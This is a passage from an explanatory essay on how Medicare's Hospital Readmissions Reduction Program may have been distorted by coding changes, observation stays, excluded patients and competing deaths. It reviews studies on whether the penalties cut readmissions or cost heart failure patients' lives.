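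A penalty for returned tickets can favor careful work if it is large enough. Suppose a hasty technician closes twelve tickets an hour and six come back, while a careful one closes six and an average of 0.6 come back. If the desk counts only closed tickets, the hasty technician scores 12 and the careful one 6. Subtracting one point for each return gives 6 and 5.4, so the hasty technician still scores slightly higher. Subtracting two points gives 0 and 4.8, so the careful technician scores higher.

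The penalty works here without counting planned maintenance, because the hasty technician's failures come back as unplanned tickets. But it does not solve every problem with rewarding speed. KV, an advice columnist for programmers, published a letter from an IT support worker whose company judged staff by the number of tickets they closed. The worker pointed out that people could appear to be top performers by picking trivial tickets. A penalty on returns could make those tickets even more attractive, since a ticket for a forgotten password is less likely to come back than one for a server that crashes weekly for no obvious reason.

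## Relabelled returns: how far did hospital readmissions fall?

Outsiders can rarely tell when a service desk has recorded a repeat outage as a storage request. Relabelled hospital returns are easier to trace, because hospitals bill Medicare for a patient's return however they classify it. Researchers can therefore check how much of a fall in readmissions came from fewer returns and how much from returns that the metric did not count.

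The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of March 2010, created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Until then, a readmission usually meant more revenue for the hospital (Ody and Cutler, 2019, *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*). Penalties began in October 2012 for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The program now also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements. The maximum cut in a hospital's Medicare payments was 1 percent in the first year and has been 3 percent since fiscal year 2015, which began in October 2014.

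### How Medicare sets the penalty

For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio, which Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, define as follows:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

The expected number is how many readmissions an average hospital would have with the same patients. The predicted number is based on the hospital's own record, but the model moves it closer to the average if the hospital has few patients. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has compared each ratio with the median for hospitals that have a similar share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

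Suppose a hospital discharges 400 heart failure patients in two years. If it were an average hospital, 80 of them would be readmitted within 30 days, but the model predicts 88. The ratio is 88 ÷ 80 = 1.10. If the median for similar hospitals is 1.00, this hospital has 10 percent too many readmissions.

Medicare then weights the excess by the condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments. If heart failure accounts for 5 percent of those payments and the hospital has no other excess, the cut is roughly 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent. If the hospital received $50 million in Medicare payments that year, it would lose $250,000, or about $31,000 for each of the eight extra readmissions.

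Most hospitals face a readmission penalty, but it is usually small. In fiscal 2026, 70.1 percent of hospitals faced a cut of less than 1 percent, 8.1 percent faced a cut of 1 percent or more, and 21.8 percent faced none, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*.

The rules changed again for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. CMS now measures performance over two years instead of three and includes patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, according to ACDIS's *FY 2026 IPPS final rule released*. CMS will next add sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will receive confidential reports on their results for two years before sepsis affects payments, starting in fiscal 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

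### An apparent success

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) was an early analysis of Medicare claims from 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007–08 and 2014–15, the readmission rate, adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses, fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent for the three conditions the program originally covered and from 15.3 to 13.1 percent for conditions outside the program.

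Most of the fall came before any hospital had been penalized. For the three targeted conditions, the readmission rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year before the law passed, 1.2 points a year between the law and the first penalties, and less than 0.1 points a year after that. Hospitals had a reason to act early, because each year's penalty depended on readmissions in previous years. But other things also changed between 2010 and 2012, including the form hospitals used to bill Medicare.

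### Fuller records of illness

Researchers adjust readmission rates for how sick patients are, because sicker patients return more often. The adjustment depends on the diagnoses that hospitals list on insurance claims, so it can change when hospitals record diagnoses differently.

Suppose 20 of every 100 patients return in both 2010 and 2012. In 2010 their claims list few illnesses, and the model calculates 19 expected returns. In 2012 the claims list more illnesses for equally sick people, and expected returns rise to 21. If the average rate over the whole period is 20 percent, the adjusted rate falls from 20 × 20/19 = 21.1 percent to 20 × 20/21 = 19.0 percent, even though the same number of patients returned.

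University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Ibrahim found that the way hospitals coded diagnoses could explain 63 percent of the reported reduction in readmissions, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. It remained unclear whether patients had become sicker or hospitals had started recording more diagnoses.

Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a simple explanation in a change to the electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, most hospitals moved to a version with room for 25. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses was 81 percent in November 2010. Two months later, 70 percent listed eleven or more.

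To remove the effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim. With all the diagnoses included, the readmission rate fell 1.04 points a year faster between the law and the first penalties than it had before the law. With only nine, it fell 0.54 points a year faster, which is 48 percent less. That is still an extra fall of 1.35 points over the 30 months.

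They do not think hospitals were cheating. The new form was unrelated to the readmissions program, which takes most of its risk information from claims in the year before the admission. A hospital would struggle to manipulate those claims. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (2019) also found a sudden jump in recorded illness when the form changed. But it found a second, modest increase linked to government incentives for health information technology, which may be an exception because it was concentrated in the conditions that carried readmission penalties.

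Ody and colleagues also questioned the comparison between targeted and untargeted conditions. Targeted conditions started with higher readmission rates, so the same percentage fall produces a larger fall in points. In Zuckerman and colleagues' figures, the targeted rate fell by 3.7 points and the untargeted rate by 2.2, but as percentages of the starting rates, the falls were 17 and 14 percent. After allowing for the different starting rates, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the decline in the program's conditions and hospitals from the decline elsewhere. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions of every kind by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

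### Hospitals that improved by chance

Some studies looked instead at whether penalized hospitals improved more than others. This comparison is complicated by regression to the mean, in which unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 100 hospitals all have a true readmission rate of 20 percent. In any period, a few will record 24 percent by chance. Medicare penalizes those hospitals, and their next results average 20 percent without any change in care.

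The data fit this pattern. *Effect of 'regression to the mean' on excess readmissions* (Mathias, 2019) reports that among 3,258 hospitals, those with excess readmission ratios above 1.0 in the first penalty period later improved, while the rest got worse. The study it describes, *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues, 2019), estimated that regression to the mean explained 74.3 to 86.5 percent of the improvement at penalized hospitals.

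A later analysis found a smaller role for chance. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Hospital Readmission Performance*, studied changes between 2016 and 2019. They attributed 35 to 48 percent of the improvement to regression to the mean, depending on the condition. After correcting for this, they still found that financial incentives were associated with better performance. The two studies cover different years, so both could be right.

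Regression to the mean can explain why penalized hospitals seemed to catch up, but not why the national rate fell, because lucky and unlucky hospitals balance out. The 74 to 86 percent is a share of that apparent catching up, so it cannot be added to the 48 or 63 percent that coding explains, which is a share of a different quantity. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, concluded that the methods in most earlier evaluations often could not isolate the program's effect.

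### Returns recorded as observation

Observation stays affect the readmission count itself, while coding and chance affect the adjustment and the comparison. A patient under observation may spend a night or more in a hospital bed, on the same ward and with the same doctors as admitted patients, but Medicare classifies the stay as outpatient care. If a heart failure patient comes back ten days after discharge and the hospital keeps her under observation, her return does not count as a readmission.

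This is relabelling whether or not anyone intended to improve the score. Hospitals can also relabel the patient's first stay. If they class it as observation, neither the patient nor any later return enters the calculation.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, tested how much this mattered. They took a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays, about 8.9 million, and used only the first nine diagnoses to avoid the coding problem. They left out returns that Medicare's algorithm classed as planned. They calculated the readmission rate twice, once by Medicare's definition and once with observation stays counted both as first stays and as returns. The table compares the 15 months before the law with the period from October 2012 to December 2015. The changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

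| Conditions and returns counted | Before the law | After penalties began | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, inpatient stays only | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Targeted, with observation stays | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other, inpatient stays only | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Other, with observation stays | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

Counting observation stays as readmissions shrinks the fall for targeted conditions by more than half and removes the evidence that the program caused it. By Medicare's definition, the readmission rate fell 0.35 percentage points more for targeted conditions than for others, which would mean about 40,000 fewer hospital stays a year. With observation stays included, the rate fell slightly less for targeted conditions than for others, and the difference could easily be chance.

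The second result depends on which first stays the analysis includes. When Sabbatini and colleagues followed only patients whose first stay was inpatient, but counted their returns to observation, the targeted rate still fell by just 0.72 points. But the rate for other conditions fell by 0.42, leaving a difference of about 0.3 points in the program's favor. Including all first stays is probably the fairer test. By the end of the study, 21.3 percent of stays for other conditions were observation stays, up from 14.1 percent, and these patients were less likely to return. Moving them out of the inpatient group would have made that group sicker on average.

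Sabbatini and colleagues think a general decline in readmissions is more plausible than a large effect of the program. Readmissions fell faster at hospitals exempt from the penalties. They also cite research showing a similar decline in Canada, which had no such program.

### Emergency visits and the total number of returns

A return to the emergency department does not count as a readmission either if the patient is treated and goes home the same day. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, counted every return within 30 days after about three million stays for the three original conditions. Of 1,064,410 returns, 36 percent were emergency visits or observation stays, which the metric does not count.

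Between January 2012 and September 2015, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges each month, while emergency visits rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022. Over the whole period, that amounts to about one fewer readmission, one more emergency visit and one more observation stay per 100 discharges. Total returns rose by about one per 100 discharges, while the official measure improved.

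The program set out to reward hospitals for preventing returns. Wadhera and colleagues suggest that hospitals had instead become more willing to treat returning patients without admitting them. That need not be bad for patients, since someone who can safely go home after four hours in an emergency department may prefer it to four days on a ward.

Their data begin in 2012, after the steepest fall in readmissions. In *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives*, Khera, Wang and colleagues (2020) used data from before the program began and found that total hospital use in the 30 days after discharge fell for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attack. Zuckerman and colleagues also combined readmissions with observation stays. Their total fell between the law's passage and the first penalties, then rose slightly. The different periods help reconcile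 the studies. Total returns probably fell for a couple of years and then rose slightly, while readmissions alone kept falling.

### How much of the shift was deliberate

Hospitals had other reasons to use observation. Medicare hired auditors who could refuse payment for short inpatient stays they considered unnecessary. Under the later two-midnight rule, a stay that crosses fewer than two midnights should generally not be an inpatient admission. A hospital responding to the audits and the rule would have recorded more observation stays even without the readmissions program.

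Zuckerman and colleagues found few signs that hospitals were deliberately substituting observation stays for readmissions. For targeted conditions, observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6 to 4.7 percent, but they were already rising before the law and did not speed up significantly when it passed. If hospitals had been making this substitution, those whose readmissions fell most should have had the largest increases in observation stays. Across 2,936 hospitals, the correlation between the two changes was only −0.03, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship.

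Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, objected that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. The rise in observation stays could account for more than half of the fall in readmissions, but about 1.6 points of that rise would have occurred anyway if observation stays had kept growing at their earlier rate of 0.02 points a month.

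However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to compare just one month at the start with one at the end. The average hospital discharged about 25 patients with targeted conditions a month, so one extra return could raise its rate by four points. Swings that large could easily hide a real trade-off.

In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) compared conditions instead of hospitals. Between 2009 and 2016, observation stays rose from 2.2 to 4.0 percent of hospital stays for the program's three original conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for other conditions. Because the increases were similar, Wright and colleagues concluded that hospitals were not deliberately using observation to avoid penalties. The comparison cannot fully exclude deliberate avoidance, because a hospital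 that changed its policy for all patients would produce the same pattern.

Doctors could also help their hospital avoid a penalty by delaying readmissions until the 30-day counting window closes, which would make admissions jump on day 31. *Evaluation of 30 day hospital readmission and mortality rates* (2019) found no evidence of such delays, even at penalized hospitals.

Hospitals could also avoid penalties through the emergency department, where doctors decide whether to admit patients who return. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (2020) covered 1.9 million return visits to emergency departments in California, Florida and New York. Of the patients with an unplanned admission, 89.1 percent came in through the emergency department, so even slightly stricter decisions there could lower the readmission rate. The figure does not show whether doctors became stricter.

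The studies of observation stays and delayed admissions found little sign of deliberate avoidance, so those two tactics probably explain only a small part of the fall. But the metric is misleading even when hospitals aren't trying to avoid readmissions. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary on Wright and colleagues' study, argues that the problem arises because hospitals use observation exactly as CMS tells them to. One part of Medicare encourages hospitals to classify short stays as outpatient care, and another part then leaves those stays out of the score. The metric still excluded emergency and observation returns in 2025, according to *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025).

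### Patients missing from the score

Until the rules changed for fiscal 2027, the program also left out a growing number of people because it scored hospitals only on patients in traditional Medicare. The share of beneficiaries in private Medicare Advantage plans rose from 19 percent in 2007 to 54 percent in 2025. People who choose these plans tend to be healthier, partly in ways that their diagnoses do not show.

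A hospital can look worse without any change in its care when healthier patients join private plans and leave the score. Suppose 15 percent of a hospital's 60 healthier patients return, as do 27.5 percent of its 40 sicker ones, for an overall rate of 20 percent. If 30 of the healthier patients join a private plan, the rate among the remaining patients rises to about 22 percent. Risk adjustment would correct for this only if the claims showed which patients were healthier.

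Chopra and colleagues recalculated penalties at 3,203 hospitals between fiscal 2019 and 2022 after adjusting each hospital's excess readmission ratio for its share of Medicare Advantage patients. They estimated that the average penalty would have risen by $30,736 a year in the fifth of hospitals with the fewest Medicare Advantage patients and fallen by $26,915 in the fifth with the most. Between $284 million and $297 million a year would have moved between hospitals, more than half of what the program collected.

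These figures depend on using the Medicare Advantage share as a stand-in for unrecorded illness, and the data can't confirm that the two are linked. If hospitals with many Medicare Advantage patients also provide worse care, some of the penalties were deserved. Chopra and colleagues control for several factors linked to quality, such as hospital size and local poverty, but warn against reading their results as cause and effect. Results also varied widely between hospitals in the same group, which the averages don't show. CMS already compares hospitals with similar shares of Medicaid patients, but this did not reduce the problem. The total that would have moved was $297 million a year with that comparison and $284 million without it.

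CMS had chosen its remedy before the study appeared. Its final rule of July 31, 2025, added patients in Medicare Advantage's private plans to all six readmission measures and ended the exclusions for COVID-19 in its quality programs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). After public comments, CMS decided to leave Medicare Advantage out of the payment totals that weight each hospital's readmission ratio and help set the size of its payment cut, ACDIS reports.

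Chopra and colleagues expect the change to reduce the distortion. They also warn that private plans' records are less complete and follow different coding habits, and that two years of data will produce noisier scores than three. With noisier scores, Medicare will penalize more hospitals for bad luck.

### Counting days instead of admissions

Medicare already has a measure, "excess days in acute care", that includes most of the missing returns. It adds up the time patients spend back in hospital during the 30 days after discharge. It counts an emergency visit as half a day, an observation stay in half-days, and an unplanned readmission in days. CMS then compares the total with the number expected for the hospital's patients.

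Counting the total days that returning patients spend on a ward rewards a hospital for shortening their stays, but not for relabelling them. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return for five days each. The readmission rate is 20 percent and the total is 100 days. If the hospital reclassifies four of those stays as observation without shortening them, the rate drops to 16 percent but the total remains 100 days. If it treats those four patients well enough to send them home after a day and a half, the total falls to 86 days.

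The measure is only a partial remedy, because a bad result doesn't directly cost a hospital anything. It is part of Medicare's reporting program, which cuts payments only to hospitals that fail to submit data. CMS is still expanding the measure. The versions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia will include Medicare Advantage patients from fiscal 2028, and a version for diabetes will follow in fiscal 2029. The readmission penalties will continue to use the narrower count.

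Counting days also doesn't separate repeat failures from necessary returns, and it leaves out patients who need a hospital bed but never get one.

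## Withheld returns: did readmission penalties cost lives?

When a patient with worsening heart failure stays at home instead of going back to hospital, the hospital's readmission rate improves. Some cardiologists have argued that Medicare's penalties led hospitals to keep out patients who needed to return, and that some of those patients died. The argument has three links, and each makes a prediction that researchers can check:

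1. The penalties made hospitals less willing to readmit patients. If so, readmissions should have fallen faster after the law passed in 2010, especially for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia, the first conditions to carry penalties.
2. Hospitals kept out some patients who needed a bed. If so, patients who received only emergency or observation care should have become more likely to die.
3. Some patients died because no hospital readmitted them. If so, deaths should have risen among patients without a readmission. The rise should have begun when readmissions started to fall, and it should have been largest at the hospitals that cut readmissions most.

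Readmissions fell faster after 2010, although changes in billing account for part of the drop. But better care would also reduce readmissions, so the argument depends on the evidence about deaths. Even a rise in deaths would not prove that hospitals had withheld care, because a hospital might have moved nurses from a program that improves survival to one that prevents readmissions. More patients could then die even if the hospital readmitted everyone who needed it.

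### Death as a competing event

A competing event is one that makes a repeat impossible, and for hospital patients the main one is death. Medicare's measure follows people who leave hospital alive. Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy (2017) pointed out in *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths* that someone who dies at home two weeks after discharge counts as not readmitted, so the death improves the hospital's score.

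In the invented example below, two hospitals each discharge 100 patients, and 25 at each become ill enough to need readmission within 30 days. At the second hospital, follow-up care is poor, and four of the 25 die at home before anyone can readmit them.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need readmission | 25 | 25 |
| Patients who die at home first | 0 | 4 |
| Patients readmitted | 25 | 21 |
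| Readmission rate | 25% | 21% |
| Rate of death or readmission | 25% | 25% |

The second hospital has four more deaths and a lower readmission rate. Leaving the dead patients out of the calculation would raise its rate only to 21.9 percent (21 of 96). Counting deaths and readmissions together would remove the reward for a death, but a death would count as no worse than a readmission.

*Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested a measure that counted patients who died in hospital or were readmitted within seven days, using 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. The adjusted odds of a bad outcome varied more across hospitals on this measure (0.48 to 1.66) than on readmissions alone (0.69 to 1.43). But the measure left out deaths at home, so those would still have improved a hospital's score.

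Researchers can avoid the problem by tracking readmission and death separately. *Pain Treatment Strategy and Readmission Rates for Medicare Beneficiaries Post-Acute Ischemic Stroke*, for example, recorded the time to each.

### The penalties for readmissions and for deaths

Medicare also penalizes hospitals for high death rates, which should discourage them from keeping out patients at risk, but the maximum penalty is much smaller. In 2016 a hospital could lose up to 3 percent of its payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2 percent for excess deaths, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Differences in hospitals' short-term heart failure mortality persist to 5 years*. For a hospital with $50 million in Medicare payments, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 million for readmissions and $100,000 for deaths.

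Hospitals penalized for readmissions in fiscal 2018 lost an average of only $217,000, according to *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. But the penalty for each excess readmission is high. MedPAC calculated that the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission was almost five times the cost of the original admission. Setting the penalty equal to the cost of the readmission would cut it by about 70 percent.

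The two measures also cover different days. Medicare counts deaths for 30 days from admission, as Khera and colleagues explain in their 2020 study, but counts readmissions for 30 days from discharge. If a patient spends a week in hospital and dies at home 25 days after leaving, the death is too late to count in the mortality measure, and the patient is recorded as not readmitted.

### Hospitals with more readmissions and fewer deaths

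Concern about this trade-off predates the penalties. Gorodeski, a heart failure cardiologist, and his colleagues noticed that their hospital readmitted 28 percent of heart failure patients within 30 days, compared with 24.7 percent nationally. Its death rate was 8.8 percent, lower than the national rate of 11.2 percent, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Reducing Heart Failure Readmissions & Rethinking Their Meaning*.

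They then compared 3,857 US hospitals and found that those with more heart failure readmissions tended to have fewer deaths. In a 2010 letter, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Chart of the day*, they suggested that "a higher readmission rate may be a consequence of successful care", because patients who survive can be readmitted.

Extra survivors probably explain only part of the difference. Gorodeski's hospital had 2.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients than the national average. Even if every one of those survivors had come back, that alone would have raised its readmission rate to about 27 percent, not 28. The hospital may also have treated patients who were more likely to return, or readmitted people sooner when they began to deteriorate, which could itself save lives.

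*Readmission rates and mortality measures* found that hospitals with high overall readmission rates were more likely to have low death rates for heart failure, stroke and COPD, but not for heart attack, pneumonia or bypass surgery.

The Chinese study *Association between performance measures and clinical outcomes in patients with heart failure* also suggests that readmissions are a poor guide to how well hospitals treat heart failure. Patients who received high-quality care had a 51 percent lower risk of death within 30 days than those who received low-quality care. Their risk of readmission was also lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

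### Studies that found more deaths

None of these comparisons can show what the penalties did, because they compare hospitals or patients rather than the years before and after the law. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes an early study that did look at the change. Gupta and colleagues used an American Heart Association registry of heart failure patients and found that deaths after discharge rose around the time the program took effect.

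Hospitals join that registry voluntarily, and it included only about two heart failure admissions per hospital per month, so its patients may not be typical. The study also left out deaths in hospital, which matters because those were falling.

National figures show a rise too. Fonarow and colleagues reported that 7.9 percent of Medicare's heart failure patients died within 30 days of discharge in 2008 and 9.2 percent in 2014, after adjustment for age and illness. They estimated that 5,008 fewer patients would have died in 2014 if the rate had stayed at its 2008 level. They noted that the rate had been falling for a decade before the program.

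The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the penalties. The table below uses their figures to compare three assumptions.

| Assumed trend without the program | Death rate in 2014 | Extra deaths in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the earlier decline | 6.6% | About 10,000 |
| Stays at the 2008 level | 7.9% | About 5,000 |
| Keeps rising as it did from 2008 to 2009 | 9.1% | About 400 |

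One year is too short to establish a trend, so the last row is only an illustration. But the death rate had reached 8.1 percent in 2009, before the law passed, so the earlier decline had probably ended by then.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, tried to account for earlier trends. They divided 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four periods of 30 months: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They had no control group, so they used the change between the first two periods to estimate what would have happened without the law. The table shows the change in the death rate in the 30 days after discharge from each period to the next, in percentage points.

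| Condition | Before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Deaths after heart failure were already rising, and then rose almost twice as fast. Deaths after pneumonia had been stable and began to rise. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as the hypothesis predicts. One of the researchers estimated in IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) that, if the program was responsible, it may have caused about 10,000 extra deaths in five years.

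The evidence is weaker when deaths are counted from admission. Wadhera and colleagues also measured deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital. Heart failure deaths still rose faster after the law passed, but pneumonia deaths did not. After the penalties began, none of the three conditions showed a significant increase over its earlier trend. Fewer patients were dying in hospital, so some who would previously have died there may have died at home instead. They concluded that their study could not establish whether the program had caused the rise.

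### Studies that found no harm from the program

Dharmarajan and colleagues used 6.7 million hospital stays from 2008 to 2014 to compare each hospital's trend in readmissions with its trend in deaths after discharge, according to *Time to reexamine, reengineer HRRP?* in The Hospitalist. If hospitals had cut readmissions by keeping out patients who then died, deaths should have risen most where readmissions fell most.

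Hospitals that reduced readmissions tended very slightly to reduce deaths as well. The correlation between the trends in readmissions and deaths was 0.066 for heart failure, 0.067 for heart attack and 0.108 for pneumonia. This is evidence against a strong trade-off, but a hospital that was improving all its care could have reduced both rates while still turning away a few patients who needed to be admitted.

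Fonarow and colleagues raised the further objection that the penalties could also have harmed patients at hospitals that failed to reduce readmissions, for example by taking money those hospitals needed for care. In the comparison, deaths and readmissions would then rise and fall together, even though the program had done harm.

In a 2018 study, Khera and colleagues tested whether monthly national trends in readmissions and deaths after discharge, from 2006 to 2014, changed slope when the law passed or when the penalties began. Readmissions turned sharply downward in 2010, but the trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. Heart failure deaths had begun to rise in 2007, three years before the law. Like Wadhera and colleagues, they had no control group and relied on earlier trends for comparison.

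MedPAC also looked at conditions without penalties, which served as a rough comparison group. It counted deaths in hospital and after discharge together. Between 2010 and 2016, the unadjusted death rate fell on average for the penalized conditions and rose for the others, the opposite of what we would expect if the penalties cost lives. The unadjusted rate for heart failure did rise, but after adjustment for how ill patients were, death rates fell for all three of the program's original conditions, including heart failure.

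Some of these researchers had a stake in the answer. MedPAC had recommended readmission penalties in 2008, and Dharmarajan and colleagues develop performance measures under contract with CMS. Their methods therefore deserve careful checking, though they may still be right.

### Patients who came back but stayed out of the count

The 2020 study by Khera and colleagues is the most direct test of whether hospitals turned away patients who needed a bed. They grouped patients by the most intensive hospital care each received in the 30 days after discharge, then compared death rates. The table shows the results for heart failure between 2008 and 2016, with patient and death counts calculated from the study's percentages.

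| Care after discharge | Patients per 1,000 | Share who died | Deaths per 1,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 225 | 13.2% | 30 |
| Observation | 17 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Emergency department only | 64 | 9.7% | 6 |
| None of these | 694 | 7.2% | 50 |

If doctors had increasingly sent away patients who needed admission, death rates should have risen in the observation and emergency groups. The trend in death rates did not change in either group when the law passed or when the penalties began. These groups also made up only about 8% of deaths, so they could not account for most of the national rise. The increase in heart failure deaths was among people who received no hospital care after discharge.

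This makes it unlikely that emergency doctors caused many deaths by refusing to readmit patients, but it does not rule out care being withheld earlier. For example, a nurse who phones a patient after discharge might offer reassurance when the patient should come in, and hospital claims would not record the call.

Many of the deaths without further hospital care were probably expected. Among heart failure patients who died this way, 45.3 percent had gone from the hospital to a hospice, which cares for people near the end of life. Readmitting them might have done little good, and greater use of hospices could explain some of the rise.

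But hospice patients do not seem to explain the result in Wadhera and colleagues' study. When the researchers excluded them, deaths after heart failure and pneumonia were falling before the law and rose afterward, IDSE reports.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies handled time. Averages over 30 months can make a steady rise look like an acceleration. This could happen if heart failure deaths were flat until January 2007 and then rose by 0.007 points a month, the rate Khera and colleagues estimated, with no change when the law passed.

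Wadhera and colleagues' method would show an increase of 0.16 points between the first two periods and 0.21 between the second and third, an apparent acceleration of 0.05 points at exactly the time of the law. If the steady rise began in January 2008 instead, the apparent acceleration would be 0.12 points. They found an acceleration of 0.22 points, so the choice of periods could account for about a quarter to a little over half of it.

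The mix of admitted patients also changed. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 14 percent between 2010 and 2016. MedPAC takes this as a sign that doctors were treating milder cases without admitting them. When fewer mild cases are admitted, the death rate among admitted patients can rise even if nobody's risk increases, just as a hospital's readmission rate can rise when healthier patients join private plans.

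Risk adjustment misses any severity that doctors do not record, which makes the program look more harmful than it was. Fuller recording of diagnoses makes it look less harmful. Wadhera and colleagues guarded against this second bias by using the same number of diagnosis codes from inpatient records throughout. Khera and colleagues also used outpatient and physician claims, which give a fuller picture of each patient.

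A good control group would settle much of this, but the penalties reached most general hospitals at the same time. The exempt critical access hospitals are small and mostly rural, so they are a poor match for the rest. Patients with conditions not covered by the penalties are also an imperfect comparison, because hospitals may change their practice for all patients.

Deaths and readmissions can move in opposite directions without a readmission penalty, as they did in Malaysia and Switzerland. *Trends for Readmission and Mortality After Heart Failure Hospitalisation in Malaysia* found that deaths in hospital fell from 6.9 percent in 2007 to 3.7 percent in 2016, while readmissions rose from 16.6 percent in 2007–08 to 19.6 percent in 2015. *Association of the Swiss Diagnosis-Related Group Reimbursement System With Length of Stay* found that between 2009 and 2015, deaths in hospital fell from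 4.9 to 4.6 percent and readmissions rose from 14.4 to 15.0 percent. Neither study tests a penalty like Medicare's, though the Swiss study did examine a change in how hospitals were paid for each stay.

Hospitals can also reduce readmissions by giving patients more help. In Sweden, *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge* compared 128 older patients who received support on returning home with 512 similar patients who did not. Within 90 days, 20.3 percent of the supported group were readmitted, compared with 33.6 percent of the others. Deaths were 11.7 and 17.0 percent, though in a study this small the difference could be due to chance. The effect of fewer readmissions on survival may therefore depend on how a hospital achieves them.

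### Heart attack, pneumonia and heart failure

For heart attack, the studies give little reason to think the penalties increased deaths. Post-discharge deaths fell slightly after the law passed, even in Wadhera and colleagues' study. Khera and colleagues reported in 2018 that the share of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving fell from 17.9 percent in 2006 to 15.0 percent in 2014. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared death rates with projections from earlier trends. By the time hospitals faced penalties, the rate was 1.52 points below the projection for Black patients and close to it for white patients.

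The studies of pneumonia conflict, but the evidence leans against harm. Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge rose no faster after the law passed. The largest acceleration within their margin of error would have raised the average death rate over the next 30 months by about 0.03 percentage points, far less than the 0.22 that Wadhera and colleagues found.

A shift in where pneumonia patients died is a more plausible explanation for Wadhera and colleagues' result than sicker patients. Between 2006 and 2014, unadjusted deaths in hospital fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percent and deaths after discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent, while the total stayed at about 13.2 percent. Hospitals had also begun to record many severe pneumonia cases as sepsis, which should have left a healthier group of pneumonia patients. The later study by Khera and colleagues, which runs to 2016, found no lasting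 rise in deaths after discharge.

Heart failure is the hardest case. The national studies found that more heart failure patients were dying after discharge and that the rise began before the law. Their conclusions differ on whether the program made it worse, but their estimates differ less. Khera and colleagues (2018) estimated a monthly rise of 0.004 points before the law and 0.010 points after it. The change could be due to chance, but their margin of error also includes an acceleration about as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues reported.

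The drop in hospital deaths does not fully explain the heart failure figures either. The unadjusted death rate, which combines deaths in hospital and after discharge, rose from 12.7 percent in 2006 to 13.6 percent in 2014, although the rate adjusted for illness fell. The penalties may therefore have led to the deaths of some heart failure patients, but nobody has shown that they did. If they did, most of those patients were probably people who never came back to a hospital, rather than people whom doctors examined and sent home.

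## Planned downtime counted as failure in power and water networks

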